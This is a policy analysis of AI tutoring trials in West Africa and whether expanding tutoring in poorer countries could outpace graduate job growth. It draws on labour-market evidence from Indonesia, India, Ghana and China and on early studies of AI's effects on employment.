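Teachers can misuse AI too. Sungu, one of the researchers on the Turkish maths trial, later ran an experiment with 193 teachers at a Turkish private school chain. FutureEd quotes Sungu's worry that teachers preparing lessons and homework use AI "as a replacement with very minimal interaction", and that the quality suffers.

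Most pupils with a phone already have access to a general chatbot, and a ministry cannot control how they use it at home. A country could therefore run a good tutoring programme in its schools and still see results fall in exams taken without AI.

### Where "two years of schooling" comes from

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google's public announcement of the Sierra Leone results, claims 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. De Simone and colleagues claim 1.5 to 2 years for Nigeria. Both figures are conversions from standard deviations, and nobody observed pupils making two years' progress.

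*Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019) provides the usual method for converting a programme's effect into years of schooling. It compares the reading scores of adults with different amounts of schooling in five low- and middle-income countries. Each extra year was associated with a score 0.15 to 0.21 SD higher. Dividing a programme's effect by those numbers gives its equivalent in years, so an effect of 0.258 SD is equivalent to 1.2 to 1.7 years of schooling.

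The conversion has several problems:

- **It makes bad schools flatter the programme.** The less children normally learn in a year, the more years any gain is worth. An effect of 0.3 SD equals two years where pupils learn 0.15 SD a year, and one year where they learn 0.3.
- **It mixes different groups.** A standard deviation among adults, some of whom never went to school while others finished university, covers a much wider range of skill than one among pupils in the same two grades. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points among adults and 60 among pupils. A gain of 0.25 SD for the pupils is then 15 points, but the conversion treats it as 25.
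- **It mixes subjects.** The pupils in Sierra Leone were learning maths, while the adults took reading tests.

Converting effects into years of schooling can also produce absurd results. De Simone and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.031 SD for each session a pupil attended, and project that 72 sessions over a full school year would add about 2.2 SD. At Evans and Yuan's rates, that is between 10 and 15 years of schooling in one year. *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019), from the American research institute RAND, describes a case where one formula turned a negative effect on reading into 37 years of learning and another turned it into minus 276. The paper recommends percentiles instead, such as the move from the 50th to the 60th in Sierra Leone.

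Even a correct conversion would not measure credentials. A pupil who has gained "two years" in eight weeks is still in the same grade, and no university or employer will treat that pupil as having two more years of education.

### From test scores to exam passes

Higher test scores produce more qualified people when they lift some candidates above a pass mark. Suppose 30 percent of candidates pass a national school-leaving exam, and scores follow a bell curve. The pass mark is then about 0.52 standard deviations (SD) above the average score. If tutoring raises everyone's score by 0.25 SD and the gain lasts until the exam, the pass mark is 0.27 SD above the new average, and about 39 percent pass. Out of 100,000 candidates, about 9,000 more would pass.

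That is a large increase for a modest gain, because many candidates have scores just below the pass mark. It is also close to the best case:

| Assumption | Share who pass |
|---|---|
| No tutoring | 30% |
| Everyone gains 0.25 SD | 39% |
| Everyone takes part, but half the gain fades before the exam | 35% |
| Half of the candidates take part and keep the full gain | 35% |
| Half take part, and half the gain fades | 32% |
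| Only 5 percent take part | 30.5% |

The last row is plausible. Google notes that when a new educational tool is optional, often around 5 percent of people use it. In its own trial, 69 percent of pupils completed the twelve hours the researchers had asked for, but they did so in lessons with a teacher present.

The extra pupils who pass would also take years to earn degrees. A 14-year-old who used Gemini in Sierra Leone in 2025 could finish a four-year degree in about 2033. Many pupils will not finish a degree, since fewer than two-thirds in the country complete even junior secondary school.

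### When the number of places is fixed

All of this assumes that anyone who passes can go on to higher education. Suppose instead that the country has 30,000 university places for its 100,000 candidates and gives them to the highest scorers. If everybody gains 0.25 SD, the score needed for a place also rises by 0.25 SD. The same 30,000 people get in, and the country produces no more graduates than before. Another 9,000 people now meet the old standard but still miss out.

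Unequal access to tutoring changes who gets in. If only half of the candidates have a tutor, they take about 17,000 of the 30,000 places and the other half take about 13,000, instead of 15,000 each. A family whose child loses a place as a result has good reason to feel cheated. Competition for such places can become political, as it did in India in 2026, when people protested over leaked exam papers. The same arithmetic applies to civil service posts that governments fill by exam.

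The number of university places is rarely completely fixed. Where private universities can open freely and charge fees, more qualified applicants probably mean more students and eventually more graduates. Public universities expand more slowly because their staff and buildings need funding. But governments often expand higher education whether or not schools have improved, as China's did. Over the next decade, the number of graduates will therefore depend more on decisions about universities than on how well AI tutors work. Tutoring could still affect the total indirectly, by making it harder for governments to turn away so many good applicants or by helping students who would otherwise have dropped out of their degrees.

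### How far AI tutoring has spread

Some governments have brought AI into schools without waiting for long-term evidence. In September 2025 Estonia began giving chatbots to upper secondary pupils, starting with about 20,000. In December El Salvador and Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans to bring the Grok chatbot to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. That is more than two hundred times as many pupils as in the three West African trials combined. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in some subjects in March 2025, but within months parliament revoked their official textbook status after complaints about errors and extra work for teachers.

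Aggarwal, the chief technology officer of Rising Academies, says in *Rori* that the company works with more than 250,000 pupils in 700 schools. That is the size of its school network, not the number of children who use the tutor.

Devices are the most obvious limit. In Nigeria, about 30 pupils shared 15 computers at each session, and every pupil came twice a week. With one after-school session each weekday, a lab that size can serve 75 pupils, so a school of 600 would need eight labs. Devices can serve many more pupils if they are used during lessons. A class of about 37 pupils in Sierra Leone used tablets for two periods a week. With a timetable of 30 periods, one set of 19 tablets could serve fifteen such classes, or about 550 pupils. Rori, the WhatsApp tutor in Ghana, needs only a basic phone and little data, which is why it can be so cheap. De Simone and colleagues put the cost of a full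 year of the Nigerian programme at 124 dollars per pupil, while the World Bank's figure for Rori is 5 dollars. For a million pupils, the Nigerian programme would cost 124 million dollars a year and Rori 5 million.

The trials also relied on help that a national programme would struggle to provide. Power cuts and lost internet connections interrupted the Nigerian sessions, and many pupils spent the first weeks trying to create accounts. In Sierra Leone, the researchers placed a monitor in every school to charge the tablets and fix technical problems. Teachers had to prepare each lesson, and the country is short of qualified teachers. A ministry that hands out the software without the monitors and the training should expect smaller gains than Google reported.

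None of these trials measured whether pupils found jobs, what they earned, or whether they voted or protested. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) registered test scores as the only outcome for the Sierra Leone trial. De Simone and colleagues predict that better English will raise the Nigerian pupils' wages by 14 percent, but they calculated this from the pay of adults in Kenya because they had no suitable data for Nigeria. The prediction also assumes that employers will keep paying as much for the skill, which is reasonable for a few hundred pupils in one city. If millions of young Nigerians improved their English at the same time and employers created no more jobs that needed it, the extra pay would probably be much smaller.

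## Whether AI will add or remove jobs for graduates in poorer countries

If more pupils become graduates, they will struggle to find graduate work only where those jobs grow more slowly than the number of graduates. Economists disagree about whether a supply of skilled workers attracts employers. Several governments have expanded schools or universities very fast since the 1970s, and researchers have studied the pupils' later work and pay.

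Higher pay for the pupils does not prove that schooling created jobs. Suppose a town has 1,000 office jobs, and a new school helps its pupils get 300 that would otherwise have gone to other people. A comparison of the pupils with their unschooled neighbours would show a large gain in pay, though the town would still have 1,000 office jobs.

### Indonesia and India: pay after primary school expansions

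Indonesia's school building in the 1970s seems to have reduced violence, and it may also have raised pay. In *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia*, Duflo compared men young enough to have used the new schools with men slightly too old, in districts that gained many schools and districts that gained few. Each new school per 1,000 children raised wages by 1.5 to 2.7 percent, which implies that a year of schooling raised a man's pay by 6.8 to 10.6 percent.

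Those numbers are less certain than they once seemed. Roodman (2022), in *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia*, a comment on Duflo's article, rebuilt the data and found copying errors that affected about a tenth of the districts. After Roodman corrected them and changed some of the methods, most of the original estimates weakened. The return to a year of schooling became so uncertain that some calculations put no limit on it. But boys' primary school completion began to rise faster in the places that gained more schools, when the programme would be expected to have an effect, and there were signs of a similar change in wages. Roodman still thinks the most likely explanation is that the new schools increased schooling, which raised pay, though with less confidence than the original article seemed to justify.

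Karachiwalla and Palloni (2019), in *Human Capital and Structural Transformation*, found that men from Indonesian districts with more new schools were more likely to work outside farming, especially in industry, which was growing quickly in those decades and could employ them. But Duflo later found that average wages fell among older men in the districts that gained more schools. The men who benefited had gained a little primary schooling, so their experience is better evidence about factory jobs than about graduate jobs.

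Khanna's *Large-scale Education Reform in General Equilibrium* estimates that cost directly, using India's District Primary Education Programme. From 1994 the programme spent foreign aid on schools, textbooks and teacher training in 271 of India's roughly 600 districts. A district generally qualified if its female literacy rate was below the national average of 39.29 percent. The paper compares districts just below that line with districts just above it, which should have been alike in most other ways.

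Khanna estimated that each extra year of schooling raised earnings by 13.4 percent, and would have raised them by 20 percent if the programme had not put so many better-schooled workers on the market at once. Most of this reduction fell on young workers, who compete with one another more than with older workers. People who would have been well schooled anyway were worse off because of the programme, while people with little schooling gained because their labour became scarcer. Firms bought equipment that suited skilled workers, but this offset only a small part of the reduction in the return to schooling.

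If that pattern holds for universities, graduates who gained nothing from the expansion and now face more competition may have the strongest grievance. But the estimate is fragile. Roodman (2023), in *Large-Scale Education Reform in General Equilibrium*, a comment on Khanna's article, pointed out that the data left out four districts just above the literacy line, three of which had received the money even though the rule excluded them. Adding all four cut the estimated effect on schooling by 57 percent and the effect on wages by 63 percent, and after further changes in method neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

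Khanna (2023) replied in *Response to "Comment on Khanna (2023)"* that Indian districts often split and merge, so the literacy rates of some districts near the line are unreliable. With the four districts included, the effect on schooling fell from 0.72 years to 0.30, and chance alone could produce an effect that large about one time in nine. The effect became statistically significant again when Khanna dropped the single district closest to the line or compared a wider range of districts. These checks reasonably support the direction of the result, but if one or four districts out of 600 can make so much difference, the figure of 6.6 percentage points is too unreliable to plan around. Crowding probably lowers pay, as supply and demand would suggest, but the size of the effect in India is unknown.

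### Ghana: queues after secondary school

Of the four countries, Ghana has the most reliable evidence on the effects on pupils themselves, because it comes from a randomized trial. In *The Impact of Secondary School Subsidies on Career Trajectories*, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2024) followed 2,064 rural teenagers who had been admitted to a public high school in 2008 but could not pay the fees. A lottery gave 682 of them full scholarships. Among the scholarship winners, 73 percent finished secondary school, compared with 45 percent of the rest. After five years, the winners scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on practical tests of maths and reading.

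Most of them had wanted a government job, usually as a teacher or nurse. At the start, 70 percent thought that finishing secondary school would get them one by age 25. By age 26, only 6 percent of those who finished had one. Most government posts require further training, which admits few people, and candidates can resit the entrance exam as often as they like. Ten years after finishing school, 22 percent of the graduates without scholarships had enrolled in some form of higher education, and another 17 percent had not but still planned to.

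Fifteen years after the lottery, women who had won scholarships earned 30 percent more than women who had lost, but men who had won earned no more than men who had lost. Part of the women's gain came from government jobs, which winners were twice as likely to hold and which paid women about three times what other working women earned.

These results are discouraging for a tutoring programme meant to raise pay through test scores. The men learned more and kept some of it for at least five years, but did not earn more as a result. The gap between the sexes may have arisen because poor families had already paid for their sons' schooling, even when the sons were weaker pupils, so the scholarships brought in abler girls than boys.

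The women's gain would probably be smaller in a national programme, because many more girls would compete for the same government posts. Duflo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simple model, in which expanding secondary school has little effect on the labour market for many years while the new graduates wait for these posts. They also found that the children of women who won scholarships were more likely to survive, so the schooling was valuable even when it did not lead to a job.

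The trial cannot settle whether schooling attracts employers, because no investor would notice 682 scholarships spread across rural Ghana.

### China: a sixfold expansion of universities

China expanded university admissions enough for employers to notice. On 24 June 1999, two weeks before the national entrance exam, the education ministry announced that universities would admit 38 percent more students than planned. By 2009 they were admitting 6 million a year, up from 1 million.

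Researchers disagree about how the first large graduating classes fared. Li, Whalley and Xing (2014), in *China's higher education expansion and unemployment of college graduates*, compared surveys from 2000 and 2005 and found that the expansion had sharply raised unemployment among young graduates, most in central China and least in the large coastal cities. Xing, Yang and Li (2018), in *The medium-run effect of China's higher education expansion*, added data from 2010 and found that this effect had mostly disappeared after five years.

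Ou and Zhao (2016), in *Higher Education Expansion and Labor Market Outcomes for Young College Graduates*, found the opposite in the 2005 survey. Unemployment fell where university places had grown fastest, but pay in highly skilled office jobs slipped. They suggest that more young people, particularly men, accepted lower pay instead of waiting for a better job. The published version, *Higher Education Expansion in China, 1999–2003* (Ou and Zhao, 2022), allowed for differences in employers' demand between provinces and reached the same finding on unemployment.

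The methods explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues compared people who entered university before and after 1999 across the whole country, so anything else that hurt young graduates in 2005 would look like an effect of the expansion. Ou and Zhao compared provinces, so they would miss any harm the expansion did equally in all of them. Whichever study is right, the early cohorts were worse off, through either unemployment or lower wages.

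Graduates have done better over the longer term. Feng and Xia (2018), in *Endogenous skill-biased technology adoption*, report that graduates' pay advantage over other workers stayed about the same until 2009, although the share of urban workers with some higher education had risen from about 18 to 30 percent. They attribute this to firms' choice of technology. A clothing factory can use sewing machines, which need many people with little schooling, or sewing robots, which need technicians to program them. When technicians are plentiful, factories with robots expand and hire more technicians, which keeps technicians' pay up.

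Feng and Xia tested the idea on more than 20,000 large manufacturers. In cities where the ministry's quotas had added more graduates, firms that relied on skilled staff invested more, spent more on research and employed more people. Che and Zhang (2018), in *Human Capital, Technology Adoption and Firm Performance*, found that industries that needed skilled workers also improved their productivity faster after 2003, when the first large classes graduated. Gu and Jia (2025), in *Rising Skill Supply, Technological Changes, and Innovation*, built a model of Chinese firms in which the supply of skilled workers was one of three causes of a 12 percent rise in productivity between 2004 and 2018.

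This is the best evidence that graduates can create some of their own jobs. But in Feng and Xia's model, firms can always get more capital at the going price. That was nearly true in China after 2001, when it had just joined the World Trade Organization and was investing an exceptional share of its income. A firm in Malawi or Nepal might find no bank willing to lend it money for robots. Even in China, the high youth unemployment of 2023 suggests that job creation later slowed.

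### Work that AI could take away

All of these expansions happened before AI could do much office work. Graduates in poorer countries who do not work for the state often process invoices for foreign banks, answer customers' questions or write routine software, and AI models can do a growing part of all three.

Economists at the World Bank warn of "premature de-professionalization", a term modelled on premature de-industrialisation. As countries grew richer, the share of people working in factories rose and then fell, and in countries that industrialised late it peaked earlier and at lower incomes. They simulated the same pattern for finance, information technology and professional services. Richer customers want more of these services, but AI lets fewer people supply them. In the simulations, the share of workers in these industries stops growing while a country is still poor, and new jobs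 are mostly in low-skill services.

A simulation's results depend on its assumptions. The share of workers in these services had already stalled in Mexico, Türkiye, Vietnam and the Philippines, and the economists do not blame AI for that. They also think AI is increasing demand for skilled services for now, and that countries that adopt it quickly could gain an advantage.

High-skill services account for no more than 3 percent of jobs even in India and the Philippines, which are known for exporting them. Losing some of those jobs would barely change total employment, but it could matter a great deal to graduates. For example, if 12 percent of workers have degrees and 3 percent work in these services, most of them graduates, then nearly a quarter of graduates work in these services.

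The Economic Research Forum's *Work in Arab economies* (2025) makes a similar case for Egypt, Jordan, Tunisia and their neighbours. The column argues that AI most threatens middle-skill work such as administration, accounting, translation and teaching, where many Arab graduates are concentrated. It predicts that AI will remove such jobs in countries that already have too few, and that disillusioned graduates could weaken trust in institutions. It gives no estimate of how many jobs are at risk or how soon they could go.

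Many of the jobs on that list are also government jobs. A ministry that employs more people than it needs is unlikely to dismiss staff because software can do their filing, but it might hire fewer new ones, which would lengthen the queue of graduates waiting for these jobs.

### Evidence of job losses so far

India's IT industry is the obvious place to look for job losses. According to the industry association Nasscom, Indian IT firms added about 450,000 jobs in the year to March 2022, only 60,000 in the year to March 2024 and about 126,000 the following year. Hiring collapsed when foreign clients cut back after the pandemic boom, before companies were using generative AI much, so AI cannot be the main cause. It may be one reason hiring has not fully recovered. In July 2025 the largest firm, Tata Consultancy Services, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its staff,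 mostly in middle and senior management. The chief executive blamed mismatched skills and denied that AI was the reason.

Philippine outsourcing, much of it call-centre work, was still growing. The industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, and its association expected about 1.9 million in 2025.

The clearest early losses were among online freelancers, who include many graduates in South Asia, Africa and the Philippines. Clients can replace a freelancer with a chatbot without firing anyone. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that, in the eight months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, advertisements on a large freelancing site for writing, coding and similar work fell by 21 percent relative to advertisements for work that AI could not easily do. They counted new advertisements, not freelancers' incomes, and the models of that time were much weaker than today's.

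The ILO estimated in July 2026 that generative AI could affect the work of nearly 80 million people in Southeast Asia, but it saw little evidence of widespread job losses, Jacques reports. The 80 million includes everyone whose tasks AI could partly do, even people it would help, so it is not a forecast of losses. Jacques also describes a Thai engineering student who worries that AI will leave fewer junior technical posts. Thailand's investment board received applications worth $27.3 billion for 48 digital projects in the first quarter of 2026, but most were for data centres and cloud services, and data centres need few staff once they are running.

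The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. It matters to poorer countries because American firms buy much of the office work that India and the Philippines sell, and because any job losses should appear early where firms already use AI widely. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree from June to August 2026. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in those months, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared it with earlier summers.

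The study found that unemployment did not rise significantly faster among recent graduates than among older graduates or young people without degrees. It also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points in general but did not reveal a significant increase in 2026.

Other researchers do find losses. Fairlie and Wu cite four such studies, including one by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used payroll records. In their August 2025 version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Fairlie and Wu also list four studies that found limited effects or other explanations. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, reports that unemployment is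 higher among recent American graduates than among all workers, and that economists are not sure AI is to blame.

Both sets of results could be right. A young programmer who cannot find a programming job and takes work in a shop lowers employment in programming without raising the unemployment rate. If that is common, AI would increase underemployment first, and a study of unemployment would not show it. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough firms use AI for its effects on graduates to show, so studies based on earlier data may have missed them.

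Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do from home. This work is also the easiest to send abroad. Some American employers may be hiring in Manila or Bangalore instead, which would help graduates there. Or AI may be taking over the work, in which case graduates in Manila and Bangalore would lose it next. Their findings fit either explanation.

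### Work that AI could create

The hopeful view starts from evidence that AI helps inexperienced workers most. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average they solved about 15 percent more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. A country short of experienced staff could gain a lot from a tool like this.

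If each agent handles 15 percent more problems and clients send the same number as before, the company needs about 13 percent fewer agents. Employment grows only if the lower cost attracts over 15 percent more business. That could happen at a low-cost call centre in a poor country that takes work from richer ones, but some clients might instead let the AI answer customers without any agents.

The gain may also go to people without degrees. If an AI assistant lets a secondary school leaver do work that used to require a graduate, employers have less reason to pay more for graduates. This would help most young people in a poor country and might reduce competition for university places. But the number of graduate jobs could fall even as total employment rose, leaving more graduates in work they consider beneath them.

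AI could also make it cheaper to start a firm, because a chatbot can draft a business plan, write advertisements and help with the accounts. A randomized trial in Kenya by Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average it made no difference to their businesses. Revenues and profits rose by about 15 percent for owners who had been doing well before the trial and fell by about 8 percent for those who had been doing badly, perhaps because the struggling owners asked about harder problems and followed poor advice. Among secondary pupils in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, the stronger ones also gained the most. The adviser ran on GPT-4, and a newer model might give better advice. The trial covered existing firms, so it does not show whether AI leads unemployed graduates to start new ones.

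A third hope is that AI will open foreign markets, since it can translate a seller's messages and correct a freelancer's English. The best evidence concerns an older technology, the machine translation between English and Spanish that eBay introduced in 2014. American sellers' exports to Latin America through the site then rose by about a tenth, according to Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu, but those sales went from a rich country to poorer ones. Better translation will help a graduate in Dakar sell to customers in Berlin, but it will also expose that graduate to more foreign competitors.

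Employers can stop hiring junior staff as soon as software can do the work, but new jobs depend on firms expanding, which takes capital, electricity and customers. So graduate jobs in poorer countries could well shrink before they grow, as they may have done for China's first large graduating classes. Without investment like China's, the recovery could take longer.

### How a small change in supply becomes a large shortfall

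In a hypothetical country, 100,000 people graduate each year and 60,000 graduate jobs open up, either because firms create them or because older workers leave them. The other 40,000 graduates have to wait, take lesser jobs or emigrate.

| | New graduates a year | Openings a year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| 30 percent more graduates | 130,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
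| 30 percent more graduates, 20 percent fewer openings | 130,000 | 48,000 | 82,000 |
| 30 percent more graduates, 20 percent more openings | 130,000 | 72,000 | 58,000 |

If the number of graduates rises 30 percent, from 100,000 to 130,000, and openings stay at 60,000, the shortfall grows 75 percent, from 40,000 to 70,000. If AI adds 20 percent to the openings, the shortfall is still 58,000, 18,000 more than today. Openings would have to grow by half, to 90,000, to keep the shortfall at 40,000.

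A 30 percent increase in graduates is close to the most that tutoring could produce. It assumes the earlier best case for exam passes, and that everyone who passes gets a university place and completes a degree. If half of the candidates take part and keep the gain, the country has about 17 percent more graduates and a shortfall of 57,000 jobs. If only 5 percent take part, it has about 1,700 more graduates, and a 20 percent fall in openings, which removes 12,000 jobs, adds about seven times as much to the shortfall as the tutoring does.

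In the table, the number of openings stays the same however many graduates there are. If firms instead created one job for every two extra graduates, openings would rise by 15,000 and the shortfall would be 55,000. China's steady pay premium suggests that openings there responded much more strongly for a decade. In Ghana, where graduates wait mainly for government-funded posts, the response is probably close to zero.

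Unplaced graduates also build up over time. If each waits three years before settling for other work, 120,000 are waiting at any time today, and a 30 percent rise in the supply of graduates would increase that to 210,000. In Ghana, some people were still hoping for a place in further training after ten years.

AI tutoring in schools would take years to add graduates, while employers can change their hiring within months. If openings fell, the first people affected would be students already at university, whose numbers AI tutors in secondary schools had not increased.

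## Whether AI tutoring should wait for jobs, and what else governments can do

Governments have to decide about AI tutoring before anyone knows how many graduate jobs AI will leave. In a country with too few of those jobs, the government could delay tutoring until the job market improves, introduce it now and treat jobs as a separate problem, or introduce it now but choose the pupils and subjects with jobs in mind.

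### The case for each answer

Hardly anyone argues in public today that AI tutoring should wait for jobs, so the case for waiting given here is hypothetical. The closest real precedent is the Eastern Nigerian minister who in 1958 wanted jobs before free schooling. A modern supporter would probably tie the spread of AI tutors to the job market rather than ban them, for example by extending them to more schools only in years when graduate openings had grown. The supporter could argue that a ministry can put tutors in every school within a few years, while offices, clinics and factories take far longer to build, and that once families expect a degree to lead to an office job, no government can easily change that expectation. The supporter could add that a civil war can undo decades of development, so even a small rise in the risk might outweigh a modest gain in test scores.

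World Bank officials want countries to start AI tutoring now. Indermit Gill, the chief economist, said that developing countries "must hurry" because AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did, according to *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the press release for the Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The report finds strong support for large-scale AI tutoring. The Bank is also fairly unworried about jobs. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2 percent in high-income countries, and could make workers noticeably more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. On this view, children who read badly need help whatever the job market is like, and education ministries do not create jobs.

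Choosing what to teach with jobs in mind also has supporters, though they write about education in general. Millican (2021), in *Education and Stability Learning Journey*, a report for the British foreign ministry, recommends planning skills training together with economic development so that the training does not raise unrealistic hopes of work. The Economic Research Forum column on Arab graduates recommends that universities combine study with time in a workplace. The proposal to start AI tutoring with basic literacy and numeracy and add skills in demand later was constructed for this report. The best argument for it is that a ten-year-old who learns to read benefits in any job market and will not be looking for a graduate job for more than a decade.

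### What a year of delay would cost

De Simone and colleagues estimated that the Nigerian tutoring programme, a six-week pilot that cost about 48 dollars per pupil, was worth 7,767 to 12,517 dollars to each pupil. They assumed that the gain in English would raise pay by 14 percent through a 40-year working life starting at age 20, and discounted future income at 3 percent a year. They also calculated that a full year of the programme would return at least 60 times its cost even if the extra weeks taught pupils nothing more. Based on the per-pupil estimate, if a delay meant that 100,000 pupils left school without the programme, together they would lose between 780 million and 1.25 billion dollars over their lifetimes.

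The estimate is too high. It puts the extra income at 392 to 630 dollars a year, which is 14 percent of the average Nigerian's earnings from work. Those figures are in purchasing-power dollars, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, while the costs come from the programme's budget and are apparently in ordinary dollars. At 2023 exchange rates, Nigerian incomes were only about a quarter as large in ordinary dollars, so the benefit should be about a quarter as large too.

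The programme also did better than most. The World Bank's report cites a review of six studies in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States, in which about 30 sessions of AI tutoring raised scores by 0.12 SD on average. That is half the gain in English that De Simone and colleagues used, and the Bank warns that early published results may overstate the average. The table starts from their lower estimate and applies these corrections in turn. The last row is an invented allowance for gains that fade and for gains pupils make by taking jobs that would have gone to other people.

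| Assumption | Lifetime gain per pupil | Multiple of the $124 cost of a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Lower published estimate | $7,767 | 63 |
| Converted to ordinary dollars | about $1,900 | 16 |
| Average effect instead of the Nigerian one | about $980 | 8 |
| Half of the gain fades or displaces other workers | about $490 | 4 |

Tutoring still pays for itself several times over, so delaying it would mean losing real benefits. But the calculation assumes that the gain in English lasts into adulthood, which nobody has observed. World Bank staff re-ran the study's code in December 2025 and reproduced every result, but they could not test what the pupils will earn as adults.

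The loss from delaying AI tutoring also depends on how the government spends the money instead. FHI 360 (2026), an American non-profit, evaluated a programme of teacher training and teaching materials that reached 607,701 Nigerian pupils between 2022 and 2024 for £22.50 each. It projected that each pupil would earn £3,301 more over a lifetime, about 146 times the cost. If that is even roughly right, a ministry that postponed chatbots and trained its teachers might lose little or nothing.

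The argument for making AI tutoring wait for jobs also applies to good teaching. If better-taught pupils are dangerous where graduate jobs are scarce, a consistent government would have to hold back teacher training too, which very few people would accept. The remaining difference is that software can reach a whole generation sooner than retrained teachers can.

### Eight years between the tutor and the job market

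Holding back AI tutoring in 2026 would not help graduates who are already looking for work, or reduce the number who join them over the next few years. A 17-year-old who wins a university place because of a tutor will not graduate until 2031. A 14-year-old who starts using a tutor in 2026 will finish secondary school in about 2030 and a four-year degree in about 2034, and a ten-year-old will finish a degree in about 2038.

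To pace tutoring to job growth, a ministry in 2026 would have to know how many graduate jobs there will be in 2034. Eight years earlier, in 2018, nobody could have planned for the pandemic or for chatbots that write software. Small errors in the forecast growth rate also compound. In the hypothetical country with 60,000 graduate openings a year, 2 percent annual growth would bring openings to about 70,000 by 2034, and 5 percent to about 89,000. The higher figure is nearly enough to absorb a 30 percent rise in graduates without adding to the shortfall. The right decision about tutoring in 2026 would therefore depend on which growth rate turned out to be correct.

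Governments can adjust the number of university places much closer to the time when students look for work. A pupil aged 14 in 2026 will apply to university in 2030, when the ministry will have four more years of information about AI and employment. Withholding tutoring at 14 would also deprive the many pupils who never go to university of whatever they would have learned from it. Those who leave school at 16 or 18 don't compete for graduate jobs, but they still benefit from better reading and maths.

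A supporter of waiting could reply that the lag makes it more important to slow tutoring early, because by the time graduate unemployment rises, several more years of well-taught pupils will already be on their way and expecting university places. That is a fair warning, so a country should start creating jobs before the tutored pupils arrive. But a government that cannot face disappointed applicants in 2030 would probably also have struggled to face their parents if it had withdrawn tutors in 2026.

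### Whether anyone could hold tutoring back

Pupils with smartphones can use a general chatbot at home, whatever a ministry decides for its schools. If a government cancelled supervised AI lessons but did not restrict phones, it would remove the kind of AI use that raised scores in West Africa and leave the kind associated with lower exam results in China. Waiting would also widen the gap between richer and poorer pupils, because those with the best phones and internet connections would keep their access, while many people in developing countries own only a basic mobile phone, as the World Bank's report notes.

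To stop pupils from using chatbots, a government would have to block them or make the companies restrict them. Nepal's experience with blocking social media suggests this could go badly. Bans on human tutors have not worked well either. South Korea's military government banned most private tutoring in 1980, and wealthy families hired tutors in secret. The government relaxed the ban in stages, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rest in 2000. In 2021 China banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, and some tutoring continued in secret at higher prices. Both governments wanted to ease the pressure on families, not to prevent unrest, but both found that parents will go to great lengths to help their children get ahead.

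China has shown that brief, targeted restrictions are possible. During the university entrance exams in June 2025, several Chinese AI companies switched off the features that let users photograph a question and get an answer. That worked because the companies are in China, the exam lasts only a few days and almost everyone agrees cheating is wrong. A government in West Africa has little power over a company in California, and would have to maintain a ban on AI tutoring for years against the wishes of most parents.

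In many places, AI tutoring will have to wait for electricity and internet access anyway. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds have no reliable internet connection.

It is also unclear who would decide to hold tutoring back. An education minister could refuse to buy the software, or a finance minister could refuse to fund it. AI companies could also limit tutoring by raising their prices. The World Bank says that firms are selling AI services below cost to win customers, so a tutor that is cheap today may not stay cheap. Foreign lenders could hold tutoring back too, but then officials in Washington would be deciding how much Nigerian children may learn for the sake of Nigeria's stability. More than 170 countries have ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights,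 which commits them to making secondary education generally available. The covenant does not mention tutoring, but deliberately teaching pupils less than the state could afford to would be hard to reconcile with it.

Governments have better reasons to go slowly, unrelated to the number of graduate jobs. Few of the trials lasted long, prices may rise, and a ministry can become dependent on one supplier. According to a summary by eTrade for all, a partnership led by the United Nations, a World Bank paper on the costs of AI in schools advises ministries to keep upfront spending low and gather evidence as they go, but warns that doing nothing could leave poorer countries further behind. These reasons might justify a year or two of trials.

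### Keeping people ignorant for the sake of order

Some governments have limited education to prevent unrest. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and ran its administration for decades. According to *Political Effects of Educational Policy in Egypt*, low standards in schools were partly meant to prevent the rise of educated nationalists. In *British Parliamentary Papers*, Morrison's notes on an official report from 1899 explain that villagers petitioned for schools, but colonial officials did not fund mass education and claimed that Egyptian parents did not want it. The policy did not prevent unrest for long, as Egyptians rose against British rule in 1919, with students among the first to march.

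The moral objection to such a policy does not depend on whether it works. The policy treats children's learning as something the state may ration for its own safety, and it harms children who have done nothing wrong. The people who propose it usually have degrees and would not deny their own children a tutor. Egyptians still sometimes complain that too many people became "over-educated" when they should have been farming or learning a craft, and a column from the Economic Research Forum calls this reasoning elitist.

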